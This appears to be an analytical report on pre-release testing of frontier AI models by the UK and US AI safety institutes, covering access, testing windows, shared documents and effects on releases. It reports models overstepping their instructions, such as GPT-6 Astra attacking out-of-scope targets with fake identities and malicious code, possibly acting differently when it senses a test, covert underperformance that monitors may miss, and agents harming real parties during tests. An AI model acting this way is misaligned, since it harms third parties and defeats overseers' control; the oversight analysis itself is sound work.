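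AISI had less access in some tests, where it used the same interface as customers. That interface returns summaries of the model's reasoning rather than the raw text, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long hacking simulations. AISI warned that these gaps could interfere with its plans to monitor summarised reasoning during cyber evaluations. Those plans suggest that AISI doesn't expect to have the raw text for every test, though it might choose summaries for another reason.

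AISI probably also had some of Astra's cyber filters switched off, because the simulations required Astra to attempt difficult hacking tasks that the filters might have blocked. OpenAI doesn't mention this in its description of the tests or say which version of Astra AISI used. The version matters because a developer may keep changing a model until shortly before release, so the results may be for a version the public never gets.

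OpenAI was more precise about two private evaluators. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested a "near-final, representative version" and could see its chain of thought for two days. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had both a helpful-only version and versions with safeguards. It is unclear whether AISI had the same helpful-only version.

AISI apparently had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, which was one advantage over Apollo. It compared Astra's reasoning with that of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies that it had read both, though perhaps only after those models were released. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought and had to use GPT-5.5 for part of its comparison.

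An institute's access to a developer's models can change quickly, as AISI's access to Anthropic's did in 2026. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off, even though Anthropic had restricted the model to selected US organisations. Anthropic then declined to let AISI test the successor, Mythos 5.1, before release, according to Ticong, who cites a Financial Times story based on unnamed sources. Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during AISI's testing, which could explain the decision, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. The restriction of Mythos 5.1 to US organisations is a less convincing explanation, because AISI was able to test Mythos 5 under the same restriction.

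AISI could still test Fable 5.1, the publicly available version of the same model, but it would have much the same access as a customer unless Anthropic agreed to provide more. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic.

| Model | Institute | Access on record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Early access, then the released product; reduced-safeguard version not disclosed | OpenAI |
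| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | AISI | Helpful-only versions; safeguard prototypes; monitors' chain of thought; tested model's own chain of thought not disclosed | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | AISI and CAISI | Several versions of the classifiers; unprotected to fully protected models and classifier scores, without a breakdown by model or institute; chain of thought not disclosed | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | Chain of thought, judging by AISI's comparisons with Astra | OpenAI |
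| Claude Mythos 5 | AISI | Version with cyber safeguards off | Ticong |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | AISI | None before release, according to unnamed sources | Ticong |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Raw chain of thought; results without written reasoning; customer interface | OpenAI |

CAISI appears only in the 2025 rows. This is weak evidence of how much it tested in 2026, because it had agreements with five developers that year but reportedly stopped publishing its research.

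### The technical documents

Testers need documents partly to know what counts as a failure. If a model answers a general question about growing viruses, that may be a dangerous failure or what the developer intended. Anthropic gave government testers detailed policy information, including specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. OpenAI gave AISI its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. With these documents, testers can show that a model broke the developer's own rules, which is harder for the developer to dismiss than a difference of opinion.

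Descriptions of how the safeguards work save time, since testers can go straight to the parts most likely to fail. Anthropic provided details of the safeguards' architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities and "safeguards reports". It doesn't explain what the reports contained, but they may have included results from its own tests. The 2025 accounts give this picture of the documents:

| Document | OpenAI to AISI | OpenAI to CAISI | Anthropic to government testers |
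|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard designs | Details of the design | Not disclosed | Details of the architecture |
| Policy texts | Guidance on biological misuse | Not disclosed | Prohibited requests and criteria for judging answers |
| Internal test results | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Known vulnerabilities and safeguards reports; other results not disclosed |
| Training information | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
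| Draft system cards | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Developers may still have shared documents with the institutes without saying so publicly. AISI very likely sees at least the parts of a system card that summarise its own findings, since they contain caveats that only AISI would have known to ask for. Anthropic also says that the institutes questioned its assumptions and identified where its threat models needed more evidence. They could hardly have done this without learning something about those threat models, from a document or in a meeting.

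Two of AISI's caveats about GPT-6 Astra suggest that it may have lacked some documents. AISI found unclear phrases in the model's chain of thought and expected that some would make sense with the right context, such as the classification levels in OpenAI's cyber rules for the model. With a full copy of those rules, AISI could presumably have looked up the levels. AISI also warned that Astra's mathematics result might be too high because of contamination, meaning that the test problems, or something close to them, may have been in the training data. Searching that data could have helped settle whether they were.

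For Astra, OpenAI also wrote an internal Safeguards Report with details it considered unsafe to publish, and published a summary in the system card. The full report informed its Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for release. A tester who could compare the report with the evidence could assess the developer's reasoning as well as its model. OpenAI says it shared detailed biological threat scenarios with "select trusted third parties", but it doesn't name them.

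### How far the institutes are an exception

Outside evaluators generally see much less than the institutes do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Charnock and colleagues find that outsiders often can't do more than query a model and read its answers, sometimes with its chain of thought. That level of access excludes the model's internals and records of its training.

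The institutes get better access to models' reasoning. AISI had Astra's raw chain of thought and apparently read the reasoning of two earlier OpenAI models, but this evidence is limited to one institute and one developer. In 2025, OpenAI gave AISI the reasoning of its safety monitors, which shows how a safeguard reached a decision but not how the tested model did.

The pessimistic description is much better supported for model internals. OpenAI and Anthropic mention no access to weights, activations or gradients in their 2025 accounts, and OpenAI mentions none in describing AISI's work on Astra. Classifier scores, which come from the filter around the model, are the deepest technical data either company lists.

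It also seems right about training records. Charnock and colleagues found no sign that a frontier developer had told evaluators more about its training data than AL1 requires, which is mainly an outline of the subjects included and left out. The institutes may have learned more in private meetings. But both companies were keen to show how much they had shared, so they would probably have mentioned something as unusual as access to training data.

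Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which measure how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They regard the first level as the peak of current practice. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions about only one system. Even with enough access to read all of a model's reasoning, AISI may still have to trust that the developer will release that same model and has fully described its filters.

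### GPT-6 Astra and the three levels

AISI's known access to Astra comes close to AL1 for the model itself. AISI could query the model, read its chain of thought and probably test it with some filters off. It is uncertain whether AISI also received a helpful-only version or versions from earlier in training. OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only version, so giving it to AISI as well would have taken little extra work.

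The documents are harder to assign to a level. OpenAI had shared details of its safeguards with AISI in 2025, and AISI may have received the equivalent for Astra, but its confusion over the classification levels suggests that it didn't have everything. AISI also said that limited testing time had made its analysis of Astra's reasoning less deep, and that it couldn't finish testing how well monitors could follow Astra when it worked as an agent. AL1 requires at least 20 business days, so if AISI had fewer, its access to Astra didn't meet AL1, whatever else it received.

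The only AL2 feature suggested by OpenAI's description of these tests is the apparent ability to turn off written reasoning, which resembles AL2's control over the settings used to run a model. The description doesn't mention fine-tuning, log-probabilities, classifier responses or anything from AL3. The access described therefore probably meets most of AL1, but it is unclear whether it meets AL1's time requirement.

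That is low for Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company calls Critical. The security company Irregular gave it 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven that Irregular classed as "Elite". Under the guidance from Charnock and colleagues, a jump of this size warrants AL2 and arguably AL3.

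OpenAI could reply that a model this capable needs tight control. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra and restricted who could use them. Fine-tuning would let an outsider produce a more dangerous version, and leaked test results could show attackers where the safeguards are weak. Sharing also carries a commercial risk, because AISI works with several developers and its staff could unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

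These concerns are more serious for some forms of access than others. AISI already reads Astra's raw reasoning and, at least in 2025, knew how OpenAI's safeguards worked, so classifier responses would reveal little more that is sensitive. Log-probabilities would mainly give hints about the model's design, which a nondisclosure agreement could cover. Activations are riskier because they can help an outsider reconstruct parts of the model, although the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and record everything testers do.

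Testers also increasingly need activations as the chain of thought becomes less reliable. After testing Astra, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model trying to underperform covertly. OpenAI is now investigating ways to monitor activations. An outside tester who has only the chain of thought faces the same difficulty, with less information about the model and less time to study it.

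## How long testers have before release, and which government goes first

AISI and CAISI rarely say when a developer gave them a model, so outsiders usually can't calculate the testing window, the time between the testers' first working access and the model's public release. In both of their joint reports from late 2024, the institutes warned that a limited period of access affected what they could conclude. The order of testing also became an issue between governments in September 2026, after the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models before AISI did.

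### The dates on record

By February 2024, AISI had begun testing models before release, according to the list of posts on its website. Jackson reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, later confirmed that AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. Neither AISI nor Clark said when the testing began.

The first joint report comes from US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as CAISI and AISI were then called. It covers the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and describes the testing time only as "a limited period of access". CAISI probably had the model for less than 54 days before release, because NIST announced its agreement with Anthropic on 29 August. AISI's access didn't depend on that agreement and could have started earlier. One passage in the report gives the release date as 10 October, which looks like a mistake, and nothing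 suggests that testing began that day.

The second report, also from US AISI and UK AISI (2024), covers OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024, and uses the same phrase about limited access. By the same reasoning, CAISI had at most 98 days, but this upper limit is too loose to be very informative.

OpenAI has come closest to giving a start date. It wrote that AISI began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent that July and GPT-5 in August, so AISI may have worked on the safeguards for up to about three months. But AISI started with prototypes and could have had much less time with the finished GPT-5.

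The evidence for 2026 is weaker. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. AISI had probably done much of the work before the announcement. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes the Cabinet Office as saying in September that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra "only last week" before its public release. The test could have lasted a few days, or it could have been much longer and ended that week.

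| Model | Institute | Access began | Release | Evidence on the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AISI | No date known | June 2024 | Tested before release |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AISI and CAISI | No date known | 22 October 2024 | "Limited period"; probably under 54 days for CAISI |
| o1 | AISI and CAISI | No date known | 5 December 2024 | "Limited period" |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | AISI | Work on safeguards from May 2025 | July and August 2025 | Up to about three months |
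| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | No date known | November 2025 | AISI tested a "pre-release snapshot" |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | No date known | April 2026, to selected partners | Findings published six days after the announcement |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | No date known | September 2026 | Tested "only last week", according to the Cabinet Office |

Six of the seven rows have no start date, and none has enough information to calculate an exact number of days. It is unclear how many other releases belong with them. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations doesn't settle this, because it appears to include tests done after release.

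### What testers do with the time

The 2024 reports describe how staff spent the testing period. For the upgraded Sonnet, they first ran trial versions of their tests on a set of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for problems that might have hidden the model's abilities. They then adjusted the prompts and test environments and ran the full set. While reviewing the results and writing them up, they still found and corrected a few bugs in the test tasks.

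Much of the adjustment concerns scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps. A model that writes a command in a format the scaffolding can't read fails for a reason that has little to do with skill. The early version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so staff changed the prompts and added ways for the model to recover from errors. They ran the full set of tests, found that problems remained, went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again. Working around the model's defect used up part of a short testing window. The institutes still warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

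Repeated attempts also take time. CAISI gave o1 40 hacking challenges and ten attempts at each, with up to 100 messages per attempt, or as many as 40,000 messages for one model on one test. On average, o1 solved 35% of the challenges in a single attempt, but it solved 45% at least once in ten attempts. The higher figure is closer to what an attacker could achieve, because attackers can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and keep trying until one does. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then read transcripts of the attempts, partly to judge how realistic the tasks were.

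Individual attempts have become much longer since. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that its staff took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, but its median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Ten runs in sequence would take almost 18 days. Testers can run them in parallel, and at $429 per successful run, ten would cost about $4,300. But if testers later find a mistake in the set-up, repeating even one run takes about two more days.

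Mistakes of that kind are common enough to plan for. Despite the five months of preparation, Zero Energy had a wrongly configured router that let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge, so part of the test was easier than AISI had intended.

### What the institutes say about short windows

Both joint reports warn that ordinary users would probably get more out of the models than the testers did, because users have longer to learn how. Both reports say that more time, more resources and more varied scaffolding would allow firmer conclusions. NIST repeated the warning in its summaries for general readers. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls the findings "preliminary" and says that more time and resources "could expand the scope of findings". *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* has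 the same sentence.

Identical wording in two reports could be a routine disclaimer. AISI was more specific about GPT-6 Astra, saying that lack of time had limited its analysis of the model's reasoning and its monitoring tests.

More time before release wouldn't remove every limit on testing. When AISI tested Mythos Preview in simulated cyber attacks, it capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The model's results were still improving at the cap, and AISI expected them to keep improving with more tokens. More time would have helped in those tests only if AISI had also raised the cap.

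Sometimes an institute can't use all the time it has before a release. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most testing only in the week of 1 October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause, so AISI may have had to leave its riskiest tests of the model until after the release, however early OpenAI provided it.

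### Models that change during testing

The institutes tested a version of o1 that lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public version. In both joint reports, they warn that an updated model could produce different findings.

The differences can be large, as Mythos Preview showed. In April 2026 it failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial control systems. A month later, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, AISI reported that a newer version had become the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Someone who saw only the April result would have concluded that Mythos could not complete the simulation.

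The length of a testing window is therefore a poor measure on its own. Testers may learn less about the released model in eight weeks with an early version than in one week with a nearly final one. Testing early and then repeating the most important tests on the final version would solve most of the problem, but only if the developer stops changing the model some days before release and lets testers use that time.

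### "Up to 30 days" in the June order

The order that Trump signed in June 2026 is the only public American document that specifies a length for early access. Under its voluntary framework, a developer may give the government access to a covered model "for up to 30 days before release", in the words of CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model two days before release would still be within the limit. The limit probably reassures developers more than testers, because it means joining the framework shouldn't delay a launch by months.

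The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to "trusted partners", not from the public release. If those partners get the model several weeks before the public does, the government could start testing well over a month before general release.

Thirty days is hard to compare with past practice because the past windows are mostly unknown. It is much shorter than the three months that AISI may have spent on OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, and close to the minimum of 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend for outside evaluators. Any 30 consecutive days include 20 to 22 weekdays, so a developer that allowed the full period would just meet that minimum if it contained no more than a public holiday or two. A much shorter period would not meet it. CAISI's unpublished agreements may allow longer.

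### The missing Mythos model

The US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in the summer before the dispute over who tests first. On 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5 came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access for every customer because it was difficult to tell which ones were foreign nationals, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. AISI was able to test Mythos 5 despite the suspension.

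The Financial Times reported in early September that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before release. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, then wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The article also suggested that Anthropic might have made a single decision rather than adopted a policy, since AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra days before and had received Mythos Preview in April. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that by 9 September some in Britain feared Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

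Concern about Mythos 5.1 doesn't explain the decision very well. Ticong reports that the model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's simulations, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the simulations don't predict real-world behaviour. Still, if the company was willing to share Mythos 5, it had no obvious reason, based on its own results, to consider Mythos 5.1 more dangerous.

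AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that AISI still had pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. He also wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

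### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which relays the report. A senior administration official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

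A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government played down the effect and said AISI continued to work closely with both companies. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. The main facts therefore come from unnamed officials in both governments. This is fairly strong evidence that the request was made, but its exact terms are unknown, and press accounts variously describe it as a request, an instruction and an order.

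It is less certain which models AISI missed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, takes Politico's report to cover those models and counts this as the second time that month that AISI missed out. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared. The models were already on the market by then, so AISI could at least test the public versions. Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI has said it didn't get.

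The connection between the request and Mythos 5.1 is also uncertain. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request. No one has published the date of the request, and the news about Mythos 5.1 came out about two weeks before Politico's story. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

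The official's claim about "every new frontier model" could still be true of GPT-6 Astra and Mythos Preview, both of which AISI received before general release. US agencies may have tested them first and finished in time. CAISI's testing dates would show whether they did, but those dates are not public.

Going second would matter most when the developer has already fixed the launch date. If a model is ready 30 days before launch and the US review takes three weeks, AISI has nine days left, even if the developer is eager to cooperate. The American argument for going first is that a model that finds software flaws is dangerous to anyone who hasn't yet fixed theirs. That is reasonable, but it also applies to British hospitals and power companies, which run much of the same software. The two institutes have shown that they don't need to take turns. In 2024 they tested the upgraded Sonnet and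 o1 during the same period, ran separate tests and compared methods.

### The reported reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. American developers could now give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to a Reuters account of the story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. According to Butcher, the Telegraph said the change restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though the original reports of the request had named only Anthropic and OpenAI.

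Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, largely confirmed the news in a speech the next day. He said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for getting ministers and technology executives talking, while the Telegraph credited Narayan's own lobbying. He didn't list the models or mention Mythos 5.1. Gemini was a convenient example because Google was not part of the dispute.

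When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Conversations with the US government had made him confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but neither government has published a written commitment. A future White House request could cut off access as quickly as this one did, and Britain would have no contract to enforce.

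AISI's Zero Energy results, published on 1 December, are the best later evidence of its access. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers can't disable them, so OpenAI was evidently still giving AISI special access. Neither Help Net Security nor The Jakarta Post reports when AISI received GPT-6.2 Astra or whether it tested the model before release. AISI plans to run the test on other companies' models, and whether those include Anthropic's most capable ones will be better evidence about the reversal than the minister's speech.

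### Use inside the company before release

A testing window ends at the public release, but people can use a model long before then. Lutnick's June order expressly covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, which suggests that employees use the company's models. Selected partners may get access next, as they did with Mythos Preview, and the general public last. A developer can use a model internally for months without any outside test and still give an institute 30 days before the public release.

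Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to outsiders. In one 2026 incident, according to Business Standard, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government website. AFP says this happened during training and Mint says during testing, but in both accounts the harm did not come from a customer using a released product. Thieves can also steal a model as soon as it is on the company's servers. Brundage and colleagues add that developers have considerable influence over when outsiders assess a model.

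Institutes could instead start testing when a company begins using a model internally, or when training reaches an agreed level of capability. Both events are harder for outsiders to observe than a product launch, so the institutes would have to rely on the developer to tell them. The model would also be less finished, and its results might not hold for the released version. This hardly matters for dangers inside the company, because employees are using the unfinished model. An institute would have to test at least twice to cover dangers both inside the company and after release, and a developer can currently decline either test.

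## What the institutes report back and how it affects a release

None of the best-documented findings by AISI or CAISI is known to have delayed a model's release. Several led developers to fix their safeguards, in one case within a business day. Measurements of a model's capabilities or behavior have had much less visible effect.

| Model and institute | Finding | Effect on the release | Who credits the institute |
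|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, CAISI | Two security flaws | None; OpenAI fixed the released product | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, AISI | More than a dozen weaknesses in safeguards | Safeguards changed; no delay reported | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both institutes | Several ways around the filters | Filters changed; no delay reported | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview, AISI | Completed a 32-step simulated attack | Limited release, with no reported link to the test | Neither side |
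| GPT-5.5, AISI | Completed the same attack | None reported | Neither side |
| GPT-6 Astra, AISI | Attacked simulated targets outside its instructions | None reported | Neither side |

### Where a finding goes

Some findings go straight to the engineers who can fix the problem. In 2025 OpenAI built special test configurations in response to AISI's results, so its engineers must have heard from AISI while testing was still under way. Engineers can repair a filter but usually can't postpone a launch. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leadership made the decision. A finding about the model's general behaviour would have to reach them to affect the release.

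The public usually learns of a finding after the release. AISI published its joint report with CAISI on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after Anthropic released the model. The o1 report came out 13 days after that model's release, and AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra came out 25 days after release. So nobody outside the company and the two governments could use the results to argue for delaying the release.

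OpenAI clearly knew about the Astra findings before AISI published its report, because it had already described AISI's tests in its system card. It could therefore comment first, whatever the formal rule was. AISI then published figures unflattering to OpenAI, which suggests the company had no veto over publication or chose not to use it.

Developers sometimes respond publicly to a finding. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI replied that two of the 19 events involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol and that the rest involved another company's models. It added that AISI had given the agents live internet access and switched off the model's cyber filters. The reply helped outsiders understand what had happened, but the UK memoranda contain no enforceable duty to respond. NIST makes clear that improvements following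 CAISI's tests are also voluntary, whereas a bank supervisor can require a remedy.

AISI also reports to ministers, who may act on a general conclusion even when it doesn't change any particular release. In a November 2026 letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, AISI wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked AISI to publish the letter. He also asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but developers can still decline.

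### Flaws that developers fixed in 2025

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is the clearest case of a finding that led to a fix. CAISI found two flaws that, in certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the systems the agent was using and pose as the user on websites where that person had logged in. The team first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent itself, and the full attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI.

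The lawyer Tom Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The product was already on the market, so the finding did not affect its launch.

AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Whittaker writes that OpenAI responded by changing the product, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its filters. After the two institutes found several ways around the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic closed particular gaps and changed the filters' architecture. It also used the findings to improve how it monitors its models and responds to incidents.

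The claims that the institutes' findings led to fixes come mainly from the two companies, which benefit from appearing cooperative. The claims are still fairly credible, because the companies had to admit to weaknesses to describe the fixes. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies fixed everything the institutes found, or how well each fix worked when the institutes retested it.

Some evidence suggests that safeguards have improved overall. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. DSIT, AISI's parent department, reported this roughly 40-fold increase in its December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI could still get around the safeguards of every system it tested. If a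 successful bypass were enough to stop a release, none of those systems would have reached the market, so developers have to decide how much resistance is enough.

### Tests of hacking ability

In 2026 AISI tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network. An expert would need about 20 hours to finish it, according to Digital Today. Claude Mythos Preview was evidently the first model to complete it, since GPT-5.5 became the second a few weeks later. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, while a later AISI post gives three. With so few attempts, the difference is weak evidence about the model's real success rate.

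AISI also has a set of 95 shorter tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as finding software flaws and breaking codes. The average pass rates on the expert tasks were:

| Model | Expert tasks passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

The top two are too close for the difference to mean much, but their lead over the other two is large enough to matter to anyone who defends a network.

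Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, but it announced the model six days before AISI published its findings. AISI may have shared results earlier, though the published accounts don't attribute the restriction to them. The accounts of the GPT-5.5 test don't connect it with a delay or a change to that model either. The result alone wouldn't have settled whether to release GPT-5.5, because it came from a controlled research environment and, as Digital Today notes, doesn't translate directly to the public version.

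These tests may affect defenders more than developers. In its Zero Energy test, AISI gave the models only an objective, and they had to work out the attack themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, as GPT-6 Astra had, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, both well under half of GPT-6 Astra's figures.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review the network's design. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, responded that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", according to Help Net Security. He also cautioned that the result didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger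 defences for technical reasons. A hospital or a bank can still act on such a warning without waiting for OpenAI.

### The GPT-6 Astra report

AISI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra describes a pre-release evaluation of whether the model would stay within its instructions during a simulated security test. AISI looked in particular for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software to reach the people who use it. It ran the evaluation with the cyber filters switched off and no live systems involved.

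Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews and put malicious code into open-source projects. The comparison with earlier models is imperfect because AISI ran GPT-5.5 on a smaller set of tests.

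Because the instructions may have been unclear, AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Unlike either older model, Astra asked for permission, and the automated replies told it to use its best judgement.

AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI concluded only that it was "possible" the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. It also noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block these attacks. The 29.2% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how often customers would see this behaviour.

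OpenAI had reported more favourable results for the same model. In one of its comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket, a software security company, complained that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the outside findings, although the system card included them. The two sets of results come from different tests, so they don't necessarily conflict. But a customer who read only the announcement would not have learned that a government body had found Astra worse than Sol in an important respect.

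OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. It said in the system card that it was confident in the release partly because its own evaluations showed Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. It also added protections for the launch, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers' copies of Astra use tools. OpenAI based the monitoring on a system it already ran internally, and attributed the launch safeguards to its experience of using Astra inside the company. *Path to Astra* likewise credits OpenAI's own investigation with the conclusion that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. AISI's findings may have strengthened the case for these measures, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

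### What has stopped a release

OpenAI cancelled the release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting accurately on its work, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. AISI had found a similar problem in GPT-6 Astra, so its report could have led OpenAI to examine the later version more closely. However, OpenAI attributes the decision to its internal tests, and the article mentions AISI's work without presenting it as the reason.

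A finding by US authorities had a much larger effect in June 2026. After officials discovered a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, an order restricted foreign access to the models, and Anthropic withdrew its most advanced ones for several weeks. *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of a Financial Times story, gives this account but doesn't identify which officials made the discovery. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, but that isn't evidence that CAISI found the problem.

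The government had to use export controls to get this result, and it did so after the models were on sale. A voluntary testing agreement would have given it no comparable power. AISI's powers are even weaker. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, which according to IT Pro was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. AISI had no veto to delay the launch and could only report that it hadn't received the model.

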